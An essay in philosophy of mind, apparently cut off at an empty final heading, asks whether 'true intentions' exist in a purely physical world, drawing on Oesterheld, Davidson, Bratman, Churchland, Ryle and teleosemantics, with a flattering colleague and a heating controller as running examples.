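# What "true intentions" can mean in a purely physical world

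## What an intention is, and what the word "true" adds

An intention is a commitment to bring something about, and it guides what its holder does. People constantly ascribe intentions to one another, often to animals, and occasionally to machines. Sometimes they also ask what someone *truly* intends. The word "true" suggests a definite fact behind the behaviour. If the world is purely physical, with no separate mind, it is not obvious what that fact would be.

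Two everyday cases show the difficulty. In the first, a colleague praises a talk you gave, and you wonder whether she means to encourage you or to win your support for a post she wants, since you will soon have a say in who gets it. In the second, someone says that a heating controller "wants" the room warm. The controller holds the room at 20°C by comparing a thermometer reading with a stored target. It turns the boiler on when the reading falls below the target and off when it rises above.

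### Intention and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses of the word. A person can have an intention for the future (the colleague plans to ask for your vote next month), do something with an intention (she praises you to get that vote), or simply act intentionally (she praises you on purpose). Your doubt about the colleague concerns the intention *with which* she praises you, because she praises you intentionally whether or not she is doing it for the vote.

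Philosophers disagree about what an intention is. Donald Davidson held in 1963 that to state the intention with which someone acts is to redescribe the act by giving the reason for it, not to refer to a state of the person. The reason consists of a favourable attitude to acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. He later saw that this leaves out people who intend something but have done nothing about it yet, such as a reviewer who has not opened the book. Most philosophers have since treated intention as a mental state. A minority, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, hold instead that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little has happened so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case that is hard for the minority to explain, in which someone means to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. He is no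 longer on the shortest route, and it is difficult to explain how his steps aim at it except by his intention. If the minority is right, anyone who searches the colleague's head for a separate item called "the intention" is looking for the wrong kind of thing.

Desire is weaker than intention. The colleague may want your favour more than anything else and still not have decided to do anything about it. Michael Bratman, whose 1987 theory treats intentions as plans, argued that even the strongest desire falls short of intention because it need not involve a commitment to act. On his account, an intention controls conduct, tends to persist without being reconsidered, and serves as a starting point for working out means. A colleague who has settled on flattery looks for an occasion and picks something of yours to admire. She probably also keeps quiet about the flaws in your talk. Bratman also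 requires intentions to be consistent, so it is irrational to intend two things that you know exclude each other, though you can want both. There is little dispute that intending something involves wanting it, at least in the thin sense of being disposed to try for it, even when the thing intended is a duty done with reluctance.

A person does not intend everything they knowingly bring about, either. Suppose a man is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and carries on after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their harm. The colleague may likewise know that praise will incline you to favour her and yet not praise you for that reason, so proof that she foresaw this effect would not settle whether she intended it.

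A preference compares outcomes and need not involve a plan. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) treats preferences as orderings of outcomes, or of lotteries over outcomes, where an outcome is an entire history of the world. He then moves from orderings to utility functions, which formally represent goals. A utility function *u* gives each possible history *h* a real number, with higher numbers for more preferred histories.

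For the heating controller, let *u*(*h*) be the number of minutes in a day during which the room stays within half a degree of 20°C. A day entirely within this band scores 1,440, a day with nine hours outside it scores 900, and a day entirely outside it scores 0. Oesterheld notes that *u* and 2·*u* represent the same preferences equally well, but stretching the scores unevenly can change how gambles rank. An even gamble between the best day and the worst has an average score of 720, so *u* ranks the certain middling day, at 900, above the gamble. If the middling day scored 700 instead, the three days would keep their order, but the gamble would rank above the middling day. A utility function therefore carries more information than a ranking of the three days. It is also only a description that somebody writes down, and the controller need not contain it.

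A goal, in the sense needed here, is an outcome that a system's behaviour is explained as serving, whether or not the system represents that outcome. A warm room is a goal of the controller because it explains why the boiler comes on after somebody opens a window. Philosophers of action commonly distinguish the activity of a fire, the activity of ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird, and the things people do intentionally, such as making a phone call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action traces the line between animal and human action at least to Plato and Aristotle. The controller fits awkwardly near the bottom of this scale because, unlike a fire, it corrects for disturbances, but it doesn't make plans or compare one means with another. A person can also have a goal without a matching intention. The colleague's habit of praising influential people may persist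 because it benefits her, without her ever having decided on it.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, or representing it, which is different from having an intention. The colleague's belief that the committee meets on Friday has intentionality because it is about the committee, but she doesn't intend anything by holding it. "Intentional" is the adjective for both nouns, which causes confusion. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", for example, means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and "intentional" there covers beliefs as much as plans.

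### Minds in a physical world

Dualism is the view that minds or mental properties exist in addition to the physical. The Encyclopedia of Neuroscience's *Dualism (Property Dualism, Substance dualism)* defines its two main forms. According to substance dualism, whose best-known defender was René Descartes, the thing that thinks is distinct from the body. The colleague's wish for a favour would then belong to her soul, and her brain and mouth would carry out the plan. According to property dualism, she has no soul and may be entirely physical, but she has mental properties, including intending, that do not reduce to her physical ones.

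Physicalism is the view that everything is physical, so the physical facts determine all the facts. It implies that the colleague's capacity to plan is a physical capacity, which depends on the makeup of her brain, body and surroundings. In *Physicalism*, an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Stoljar (2025) reports that the view became dominant in philosophy around the 1960s and has remained so. He adds that physicalism is a claim about what people are like, and that it does not imply that neuroscience should replace psychology or that a sentence about someone's anxiety means the same as a sentence about neurons.

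Physicalism also does not require every real thing to be a separate physical object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) uses the example of the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. The court does not seem to be identical with any physical object, including its building, but physicalism may still be true provided that the facts about the court depend on physical facts. The same could be true of an intention, so a physicalist can accept that the colleague intends to win a favour without expecting to find one particular clump of cells that is the intention.

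Philosophers usually call this kind of dependence supervenience. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. David Lewis illustrated the idea with a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but these properties are patterns in the dots, so two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless at least one dot differs. If the colleague's intentions supervene on the physical, then she has the same intentions in any world whose whole physical history is identical to this one's.

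The clause about the whole history matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* describes a forger who copies an El Greco perfectly, molecule for molecule. The copy is still a forgery, because El Greco did not paint it. The difference is physical, but it lies in the canvas's history rather than in the canvas itself. Mental states may work in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* discusses examples from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge that seem to show that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on her environment. Two colleagues with identical brains might therefore differ in what they intend, and this would be compatible with physicalism as long as their pasts or surroundings differ physically.

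Many philosophers now think supervenience is too weak to define physicalism. A "necessitation dualist" holds that mental facts differ in nature from physical facts, but that the physical facts make them inevitable. On this view, supervenience holds but physicalism is false. The argument below assumes only that physicalism requires supervenience, and almost nobody defends a version of physicalism without it.

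### Three readings of "true intention"

In its most ordinary use, a true intention is what someone sincerely intends, as opposed to what she professes or seems to intend. *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* (2017), a psychology paper on lies about the future, defines a true intention as one about a future action that a person claims she will perform and intends to perform, and a false intention as one about an action that she claims she will perform but does not intend to. The experimenters asked participants to convince another person that they were going to build a cardboard toy car. They told one group that it would build the car and another that it would not. When participants rated how much they expected to build it on a seven-point scale, the truth tellers averaged 5.93 and the liars 2.87. The experimenters stopped everyone before any building began, so the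 truth tellers had true intentions even though they never built the car.

The experiment also tested whether liars and truth tellers pictured the task differently. Participants watched a film of the car being assembled and pressed a key whenever a meaningful step ended. The experimenters expected liars to think of the task more abstractly and mark fewer steps, but the averages were almost the same, 12.54 for liars and 12.92 for truth tellers. The sample of 121 was smaller than planned, and a single measure could easily miss a difference of another kind. The distinction between the groups is still real, and the experimenters knew who was lying because they had assigned the lies. They did not ask what intending to build a car consists in, and they did not need to know.

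On the sincerity reading, asking about the colleague's true intention means asking whether her praise is meant to encourage, as she presents it. The psychologists' definition has to be stretched a little to fit, because she makes no claim about a future act, but the contrast between what she presents and what she is after is the same. A fault might make the controller hold the room at 18°C while its display reads 20°C. Its apparent goal would then differ from its actual one, but this would hardly be insincerity, because the controller professes nothing.

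*Inner cause.* "True intention" can also mean the inner state that produces the action. For the colleague, this would be whatever state led to her praise. For the controller, it would be the stored target, which together with the thermometer reading switches the boiler. The target controls what the device does and persists until somebody changes it, but it may not count as an intention, because the controller does not reason from it about means, which Bratman's account requires.

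This reading needs care even for people, because an intention can cause an action in the wrong way. Suppose the colleague plans to flatter you next week, and the plan makes her so nervous that she blurts out a compliment today. Her intention caused the compliment, but she did not give it intentionally. So the inner state has to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can specify what that way is.

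An inner cause can be physical. A common argument for physicalism relies on the premise that beliefs and desires cause human actions. It adds that everything in the world that has a cause has a physical cause, so human actions have physical causes, and it concludes that beliefs and desires are themselves physical. The version in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leaves one assumption unstated, that an action does not have both a physical cause and a separate mental cause, each sufficient on its own. A dualist can reject that assumption and place the inner cause in the soul. The inner-cause reading is therefore compatible with physicalism but does not imply it.

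On the last and most ambitious reading, a true intention is a *hidden further fact*, one that the physical facts do not fix. A complete list of the physical facts about the colleague would include every state of her brain, her whole past, and everything she would have said had you been sick that day or had no say over the post. On this reading, even someone who reasoned perfectly from that list could not work out what she *really* intended.

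Someone who had listed the controller's wiring, its target and every possible response of the boiler could still ask whether the controller really wants the room warm. Few people are inclined to think there is a further fact in this case, though many are in the colleague's. The difference may come from the richness of human mental life, or from the experience of having intentions oneself, but it does not follow that her list leaves anything out. The best-known argument that a physical list must be incomplete concerns consciousness. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room, and who seems to learn something when she first sees a blue sky. If the argument works, it is a problem for physicalism as a whole, but it does not by itself show that Mary's *intentions* are further facts.

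Only this reading conflicts with physicalism by definition. If the colleague's true intention is a hidden further fact, then she could intend to encourage you in one world and to win a favour in another, physically identical world. Physicalism rules this out because it requires supervenience, which means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The other readings don't imply that such a pair of worlds is possible. The difference between what the colleague professes and what she intends can be a physical difference, and the state that produced her praise can be a state of her brain. These readings may still fail for other reasons. For instance, there might be no single state of her brain that produced the praise, and then a question about "the" state that produced it would have no answer.

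One question is which of these readings still makes sense if there is no separate mind. The other is whether anyone needs such a reading to infer a goal from data. You might notice that the colleague praises only people with a vote, and an engineer might work out the controller's target from a week of temperature records, without either of you settling what an intention is. Oesterheld denies that "true intentions" exist in a purely physical world, yet sets out to calculate how probable it is that a given physical object has a given goal. This raises the question of whether such a probability can mean anything if there is no true goal for it to be about.

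## The argument that a purely physical world contains no true intentions

Oesterheld denies, almost in passing, that a purely physical world contains true intentions. He proposes to treat a utility function as a hypothesis about the "true intentions" of a structure, meaning a physical object described only by the states of its parts at a time. He then observes that a non-dualist world contains nothing but the structure itself, and concludes that the true intentions "do not really exist". This conclusion depends heavily on what he takes a physical world to contain.

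Oesterheld models a purely physical world as a cellular system, which consists of a set of cells *C*, a finite set *S* of states that a cell can be in, and a rule *d* that gives the next state of the whole world for each current state. For example, three cells that can each be on or off have 2³ = 8 possible arrangements, so *d* is a table with eight rows. A structure is a finite group of cells with their current states, such as a left-hand cell that is on and a middle cell that is off. Anyone who knows the current arrangement and the table can work out the entire future, but neither includes a goal. He illustrates the difficulty with a pattern from Conway's Game of Life, a much larger cellular system, and remarks that it is very unclear what the agents in it are and what they prefer.

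The argument has three steps:

1. A purely physical world contains only structures and the laws by which they change.
2. A true intention, as the thing one infers from a structure, would be something besides the structure.
3. Therefore a purely physical world contains no true intentions.

Oesterheld needs the middle step, here called the separateness premise, to reach the conclusion, but he does not state it. The way he sets up the inference makes the premise look natural. In a footnote he likens a structure with several goals to a patient with several diseases, which a doctor infers from the symptoms. An infection is separate from the fever it causes. When you infer the colleague's intention from her praise, you are likewise guessing at something you have not observed, since you have not seen inside her head. Oesterheld's data, however, are the structure itself, cell by cell, so the hypothesis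 cannot be about an unobserved part of it. He makes the same point about "expected utility", his term for the average of the utility functions a structure might have, weighted by their probabilities. The term usually suggests that there is also an actual utility, but he writes that here we only imagine that there is one and that we are trying to find it.

### Agents placed outside the world

Oesterheld also explains why people expect to find an actual utility function. Economists and game theorists usually model an agent and an environment that act on each other. The modeller supplies the list of agents and the utility function of each. John Harsanyi's formal version of utilitarianism, for example, adds up the utilities of all the agents, taking both the agents and their utilities as given. Oesterheld calls this a dualism of consciousness and matter, because no physical law governs the agents'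 thoughts and their utility functions do not depend on how they are physically built. The assumption suits games such as chess, where the player is not on the board and does not decide during play what counts as winning. But people are part of the world they act on, and their preferences result from physical processes in their bodies.

Suppose an economist models the colleague's praise as a move in a game. In one version her utility is 1 if she gets the post and 0 otherwise. In another it is 1 if you give a second talk and 0 otherwise. If praise makes both outcomes more likely, she praises you in both versions. The economist could also build the game so that the two outcomes always occur together. Then no move in any possible play would distinguish the two players, but they would still want different things, because the economist gave them different utility functions. Inside the model, what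 the colleague wants is a further fact that no play of the game would reveal.

"Dualism" is a strong word for this. An economist may believe that every preference is a state of a brain and still leave brains out of the model for convenience, so the charge applies to the structure of the model rather than to the beliefs of the people who use it. The charge does explain why "her real utility function" sounds like the name of something definite, since in the model there always is one. But it gives no reason to think that a person who is part of the physical world lacks goals. Oesterheld complains that the usual models leave open which objects are agents and what an object's utility function is, but someone could share that complaint and still hope for answers.

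### Reduction or elimination

The separateness premise is the weak point of the argument. The warmth of the room that the heating controller regulates is the motion of molecules in the air and walls. A complete list of the molecules and their motions would have no extra entry for warmth, yet the room is warm. Digestion consists entirely of chemical reactions and muscle movements, and nobody concludes from this that people do not digest their food.

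In the English Court of Appeal case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), Lord Justice Bowen said that what someone has in mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though very difficult to prove. A company's directors had issued a circular inviting loans, which said the money would pay for completing alterations to the buildings, buying horses and vans, and developing the supply of fish. Edgington lent money, lost it, and sued for deceit. Bowen was replying to the directors' counsel, who argued that the circular had only stated an intention, so the directors were not liable merely because they had not carried it out. Bowen reluctantly concluded from ordinary evidence that the directors' "true objects" were not the ones in the circular. The company owed £5,000 to its bankers and £5,000 to another lender, it had to find £3,500 in mortgage instalments before April 1884, and the directors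 had made damaging admissions under cross-examination.

Bowen used "true" in its ordinary sense, to contrast the directors' actual aims with the aims they stated. His remark is not an argument in metaphysics, and a dualist judge could have made it. But it shows a gap in Oesterheld's inference. If digestion can be a fact while consisting only of physical processes, physicalism alone does not show that an intention can't be a fact in the same way.

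Philosophers distinguish two ways that science can change an everyday notion, reduction and elimination. Light is an example of reduction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* explains, physicists came to identify light with a form of electromagnetic radiation. They revised much of what people had believed about light, but they did not conclude that it didn't exist. Demons are an example of elimination. People stopped believing in them because nothing in the modern understanding of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome is enough like a malevolent spirit to be called a demon. Physicalism does not determine whether intentions will be reduced or eliminated. The encyclopedia's entry on physicalism lists whether there are mental states at all among the questions that physicalism leaves open.

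W. V. O. Quine asked whether a physicalist who speaks only of bodily states has rejected pain and anger or explained what they are, and he thought there was no real difference. For intentions the difference does seem to matter. Bowen's finding was true if the directors' brains and conduct contained something enough like an aim of paying off debts, and false if they did not, however sensible it was to order the directors to pay. A milder possibility is that "intention" is like "weed", which picks out real plants but is of no use to botanists because it groups plants by what gardeners dislike. The colleague would then still have intentions, but the category, though good enough for a court, would be too crude for a science of the brain.

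### Churchland's stronger denial

Some philosophers expect us to stop believing in intentions, as we stopped believing in demons. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that everyday psychology is a theory, and quite probably a false one. One of its laws is that if someone wants an outcome, believes that a certain act would bring it about and can perform the act, she will perform it unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way. You rely on this law when you explain the colleague's praise by her wish for the post.

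Churchland grants that people predict one another remarkably well using everyday psychology, but he objects that it fails to explain mental illness, creative imagination, sleep, memory, and the ability to catch a ball on the run. Learning is especially hard for it to explain. It treats learning as storing and handling beliefs, but infants have to learn how to handle beliefs in the first place, so some learning must work in another way. Churchland also points to the theory's history. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, but they now explain only the higher animals this way. Even human behaviour, he claims, we explain hardly any better than Sophocles did. Finally, he argues that everyday psychology doesn't fit with the rest of science, while physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly fit together.

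Churchland concludes from this only that elimination is a serious possibility, and even that may be more than some of the evidence supports. Nobody explains sleep by what the sleeper intends, so a theory of intentions that does not cover sleep has made no false prediction about it. The point about learning is stronger because it concerns beliefs themselves, but it shows that the mind involves more than beliefs, not that beliefs do not exist. The lack of fit with neuroscience is the most serious consideration, and its weight depends on discoveries that Churchland could only anticipate. Some philosophers object that intentions are abstract causal roles and so need no close match in the brain. Churchland replies that alchemists could have defended their "spirits" of mercury and sulphur in the same way.

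Any eliminativist also has to explain the differences between people that we describe in terms of intentions. In the toy-car experiment, the truth tellers expected to build the car far more than the liars did, and something in the participants produced this gap. Churchland would have to expect a mature neuroscience to describe that something in terms as different from "intending to build a car" as modern chemistry is from alchemy. That could happen, but it would be a discovery about brains, whereas Oesterheld's argument is supposed to work for any physical world, regardless of what we discover about brains.

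A common objection is that eliminativism refutes itself. C. D. Broad raised a version in 1925, arguing that the view presupposes that people make mistaken judgments, which are themselves mental states. In the version Churchland discusses, a sentence is only a string of noises unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so the eliminativist's own sentence is meaningless and cannot be true.

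Churchland replies that the objection assumes a theory of meaning built on the psychology in dispute. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone might have argued that it was self-refuting to deny the existence of "vital spirit", the substance that supposedly distinguished living things from dead ones. Without vital spirit, the critic would be dead and his words would mean nothing. The parallel does show that the objection begs the question. It also shows that eliminativists still need to explain how communication works, because biologists can now explain life without vital spirit, whereas Churchland only sketches how people might communicate without beliefs and intentions.

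### What a soul would add

One might expect a dualist world to contain the true intentions that a physical world seems to lack. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacked this idea as "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". The doctrine holds that each person has two histories, a public one in the body and a private one in the mind that only that person can observe. It also holds that a private act of will, or "volition", causes each deliberate action. The true intention behind the colleague's praise would then be an event in her private history.

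Ryle objected that nobody could check whether such an event caused an action. An observer can only infer a volition from the action it supposedly caused, so on this doctrine no judge or parent ever knows whether an action deserves blame. A confession would not help, because making it is another bodily movement. Even the person who pulls a trigger could not be sure that her volition moved her finger, since the link between the two is mysterious. Yet people judge blame all the time. To decide whether a boy is to blame for tying the wrong knot, we find out whether he had learned the right one and whether anything prevented him from tying it, without asking what volitions he performed.

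A dualist can answer that science accepts many things that nobody observes directly. Churchland, who is not a dualist, holds that one person's belief about another's mental states is a hypothesis, credible to the degree that it explains and predicts behaviour better than its rivals. The dualist can say the same about volitions. This meets Ryle's objection where volitions affect what people do, but it does not support a hidden further fact. If two physically identical worlds differ only in what the colleague intends, she says and does the same things in both, so successful predictions of her behaviour could not favour one intention over the other.

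Ryle's other argument concerns what makes an action voluntary. According to the doctrine, pulling a trigger is voluntary because a volition caused it. But thinking can be voluntary too, as when somebody resolutely works at an algebra problem, so is a volition itself voluntary? If it is not, it seems absurd to call its effect voluntary. If it is, a previous volition must have caused it, and another before that, without end. A dualist can naturally answer that only other things need a volition as their cause, and that a volition is voluntary because it is itself an exercise of the will. This stops the regress but leaves voluntariness, which volitions were supposed to explain, unexplained. The regress does not depend on souls, since a physicalist who held that an action is voluntary only if a decision in the brain caused it would face the same question about the decision, and could give the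 same answer.

These two arguments alone do not refute Descartes's dualism, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reports that many readers thought Ryle had finished it off. A more damaging difficulty here is that the same question arises about a soul as about a brain. Suppose the colleague has a soul, and someone lists every state it passes through. One can still ask what makes one of those states an intention to win your vote rather than an intention to encourage you, just as one can ask this about a state of her brain. If having nothing besides a brain rules out true intentions, then having nothing besides a brain and a soul should rule them out too.

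A dualist may reply that states of a soul are by nature about things, and that their owner knows directly what they are about. Ryle pointed out that Freud's evidence counts against the second claim, because people act on impulses they sincerely disown. The first claim places the fact about what a person truly intends in the soul, but doesn't explain what that fact consists in.

### What the argument excludes

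Ryle thought that believers in the ghost had made what he called a category mistake. His example is a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything he has seen is organised, not another building. Someone who knew all about the colleague's brain, her past and what she would do in every situation, and still asked for her true intention, might be making the same mistake. The separateness premise can easily lead to a different mistake, which a guide would make by telling the visitor that Oxford has no University because it contains only colleges, libraries and offices.

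The phrase "nothing but the structure itself" is also a problem because a structure is only one object at one time. If what the colleague intends depends partly on her surroundings, as the examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest, then her intention involves more than the structure but may still be wholly physical. Oesterheld's data include the time at which a structure exists, because otherwise he would have to assign the same utility functions to identical structures at different times.

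The argument works if "true intention" means a hidden fact beyond the physical ones, since physicalism rules out such facts. This conclusion is less trivial than it looks, because the economist's model makes such facts seem ordinary. But the argument does not eliminate the difference between what Edgington's directors professed and what they were after, or show that no physical state led them to issue the circular. Rejecting that difference and that state would require something like Churchland's case, which is still unproven.

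Oesterheld may also be right that there is no actual utility function, even if there are intentions. The controller's stored target of 20°C is a physical state that anyone with the right instruments could read. But the wiring doesn't contain a utility function that counts the minutes the room spends within half a degree of the target, or one that counts the minutes within a quarter of a degree. An engineer could therefore agree with Oesterheld about utility functions and still say that the target is real, since changing it to 18°C would make the boiler switch off sooner.

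## Intentions as physical states inside the system

Inner-state realism is the view that an intention is a physical state inside the system that plays a certain causal role. If it is correct, there is a fact about what the colleague truly intends, and that fact lies at least partly in her brain, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Realists reject Oesterheld's separateness premise because they hold that a true intention is part of the system's physical structure, as the stored target is part of the heating controller.

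### Functional roles

A state's functional role consists of what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what it causes in turn. The controller's target has a simple role. Turning a dial sets it, and it combines with the thermometer reading to switch the boiler on or off. The target might be a number in a memory chip in one model and the position of a metal contact in an older one. These have little in common physically, but both are targets because they play this role.

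Intentions are harder to define this way, because an intention leads to action only in combination with beliefs, and beliefs lead to action only in combination with something the person is after. Neither can come first in a definition. David Lewis's answer, in a 1972 paper called "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications", was to define them together. For the colleague, one might start from three everyday claims:

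- Learning that you have a say over the post tends to produce her intention to win your vote.
- This intention, together with her belief that praise pleases you, tends to make her praise you when you meet.
- The intention lapses once the committee has voted.

If we replace "her intention to win your vote" with *x* and "her belief that praise pleases you" with *y*, the claims become a condition *R*(*x*, *y*) that mentions only causes, effects and ordinary events such as meetings and votes. The colleague intends to win your vote if and only if there are states *x* and *y* that satisfy *R* and she is in *x*. If the state that satisfies the condition in her is a pattern of neural activity, that pattern is her intention, though the condition does not require *x* to be made of neurons. A serious definition would need a long list of claims, because many unrelated states could satisfy only three.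 Some everyday claims about the mind are probably false, so Lewis required only that the states come close to satisfying the list. If nothing in anyone's brain came close, Churchland would be right that there are no intentions.

### Two reasons and one "because"

A list of roles does not yet settle which of the colleague's states lies behind a particular compliment. The best-known argument that there is a fact about this comes from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper that Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. He was arguing against philosophers, many of them influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a reason explains an action by making sense of it and not by causing it. Davidson agreed that a reason makes sense of an action, but he thought this left something out. His argument runs roughly as follows:

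1. A person can have two reasons for doing something, do it, and act on only one of them.
2. Both reasons make sense of the action, so making sense of it cannot be what distinguishes the reason she acted on.
3. What distinguishes it is that she acted *because* of that reason.
4. The only satisfactory account of this "because" is that the reason caused the action.

Suppose the colleague thinks your talk deserved encouragement and likes to encourage people. She also wants your vote and believes praise will help her get it. Either reason would explain the compliment, and she would use the same words and tone for both. But perhaps only her wish for your vote moved her to speak, and her kindness, though real, played no part. This case differs physically from the reverse because a different state started the process that led her to speak. You were wondering about that difference when you asked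 what she truly intended.

The colleague may herself be wrong about which motive led her to act. Davidson imagines someone who wants to spare a man pain and also wants him out of the way. This person poisons him but is mistaken about which motive led to the act. The sincerity reading and the inner-cause reading of "true intention" can therefore give different answers. The colleague might sincerely say that she meant to encourage you when only her wish for your vote caused her to act.

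Asking whether she would have praised you if you had no vote can give the wrong answer about what caused the compliment. Suppose that without the wish for your vote, her kindness would have produced the same compliment a moment later. Then she would have praised you anyway, although kindness did not cause the compliment she actually gave. Similarly, suppose two people throw stones at a window, and the first stone breaks it but the second would have broken it otherwise. We would still think there is a fact about which stone broke the window, and we could find out by tracing the stones' paths. A realist would likewise trace the process that led from each of the colleague's states towards her speech.

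If both reasons contributed and neither would have been enough alone, she acted on both and had no single true intention. There may also be no answer to which reason contributed more, just as there is no answer to whether a rectangle owes more of its area to its width or its height. Davidson's argument allows for facts about true intentions, but it does not guarantee that every action has exactly one.

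Some of Davidson's opponents replied that causes require laws, and that no law connects wanting votes with praising talks. Davidson accepted that some law must cover the two events, but said it need not describe them in the words we use. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, no one looks for a law about events reported on those pages. The laws behind the colleague's compliment may be neurological, chemical or physical. Davidson later argued that each mental event is a physical event, even though no strict laws cover events described in psychological terms. If so, wanting a vote might be a different kind of brain state in the colleague than in you, and there might be no general method for finding it.

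*Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, credits Davidson's paper with restoring the causal view as the dominant one. The fourth step can still be challenged, because it depends on there being no good rival account. According to *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, Davidson's side can explain why a person acted on one reason rather than another only by adding that some reasons are motivationally stronger, and philosophers who deny that reasons are causes can say this too. The objection weakens the claim that only a causal account will do, but it leaves open what "stronger" means. If the stronger reason is the one with more power to produce the action, strength is itself a causal notion. If it is the one the person thinks is better, it may not be the one she acted on, since, as Davidson pointed out, people sometimes act against their own best judgement.

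The argument is the best case that there is a fact about what the colleague was after, but it supports slightly less than inner-state realism, because the causes in it are the favourable attitude and belief that Davidson describes, not a separate state of intending. A realist about intentions has to explain what that separate state does that a desire and a belief do not.

### Bratman's plans

Bratman's theory of plans gives an intention a distinctive functional role, which he used to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) he compares two bomber pilots. One plans to kill the children in an enemy school to terrorise the population into surrender. The other plans to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the same deaths, and both may think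 the raid worthwhile, but only the first intends the deaths.

Bratman finds the difference in how each pilot would think and act. The first has to work out how to kill the children, and the second doesn't. The first has to reject a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school, because it conflicts with his plan. The second can order the troop movement without giving up anything he intends. If the children move to another building, the first will redirect his attack, while the second will still aim at the factory.

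The same tests apply to the colleague. If she intends her praise to win you over, she will avoid doing other things that would annoy you before the vote, and if you fail to hear her, she will probably say it again. If she only foresees that the praise will win you over, she may still repeat it, because you have to hear encouragement for it to work, but she will not care whether you hear it before or after the committee meets. Physicalism can account for these dispositions, and she can have them without ever having thought the words "I will flatter him for his vote".

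Plans are usually incomplete. The colleague may have settled on winning your favour without having decided how, so a realist should not expect to find a detailed script of next week's conversation in her brain. Plans can also settle a choice between equally attractive options. Someone with no reason to prefer one of two routes home still has to take one, and once she has decided, she stops deliberating. Her decision explains why she turns left at the junction, which her desires and beliefs don't explain because they favour both routes equally.

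### Whether history fixes content

A state's role may make it an intention, but the realist must also explain what makes it an intention to win *your vote*. The state's content can't simply be whatever outcome it tends to produce, because intentions can fail. The colleague's flattery might be so clumsy that it regularly loses her votes, even though she intends to win them.

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed versions of teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents by its function, and its function by its history. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan argues that a thing's function depends on what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind was reproduced. Almost all sperm cells fail to fertilise an egg, but this is still their function, because sperm cells exist now as a result of the few that succeeded. Likewise, an intention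 represents the outcome it has the function of bringing about, and it keeps this function when it fails.

This committee played no part in human evolution, so the colleague's intention can't have been selected for winning votes on it. Millikan answers this problem with the example of a chameleon. Evolution selected the mechanism that matches a chameleon's skin to its surroundings, so when the animal sits on a surface no chameleon has sat on before, its new skin pattern has the function of matching that surface. The human ability to form plans could give new intentions new functions in the same way.

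In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relies on learning during an individual's lifetime. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone, because pressing then has brought food. A state in the rat that registers the tone now causes pressing, and the food explains why this connection formed. For Dretske, this is why we can say that the rat presses *for* food. On this approach, if favours from influential people have trained the colleague to praise them, she is after favours, and if the pleasure on people's faces trained her, she is after their pleasure. She could behave exactly the same way today with either history. However, the approach seems better suited to goals than to intentions, since a habit can persist because it is rewarded, even if the person never made a plan.

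Davidson invented the standard test for such accounts in a 1987 paper, "Knowing One's Own Mind". He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that the creature has no thoughts. It cannot *recognise* a friend, for example, because it has never met anyone.

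Suppose a swamp duplicate of the colleague appears outside the lecture room and praises your talk. Her brain state is the same as the colleague's and will cause the same flattery, the same care not to annoy you and the same loss of interest after the vote. She intends to win your vote if present roles alone fix content, but not if history is also needed, because none of her states has been selected or learned for anything. Many people find it hard to accept that she lacks this intention, since the prediction that she will try to please you until Friday would be correct.

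Defenders of the historical accounts mostly accept the verdict but deny that it counts against them. Millikan treats her theory as a claim about what human thoughts actually are, so she holds that it need not fit an imaginary duplicate, just as a theory of water need not fit an imaginary liquid that merely looks like water. Dretske distinguishes the event that triggers a movement from whatever shaped the system so that this event causes this movement. The colleague's duplicate has the trigger but lacks the history that would explain, in his sense, why she is built to respond to it with praise. This answers the complaint that the past cannot move anyone's lips, but it does not explain why the past should matter to someone who wants to know what the duplicate is up to now. Dennett's vending machine raises a similar doubt about content that depends on more than the mechanism, because which country's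 coins it detects arguably depends on where its owners use it.

Like the El Greco and its perfect copy, the colleague and her duplicate differ in their pasts, so physicalism allows either verdict. If present roles are enough, a complete account of how the colleague's brain works and is connected to her surroundings would settle what she intends, but if history matters, examining her brain alone could not.

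### Decoding a covert choice

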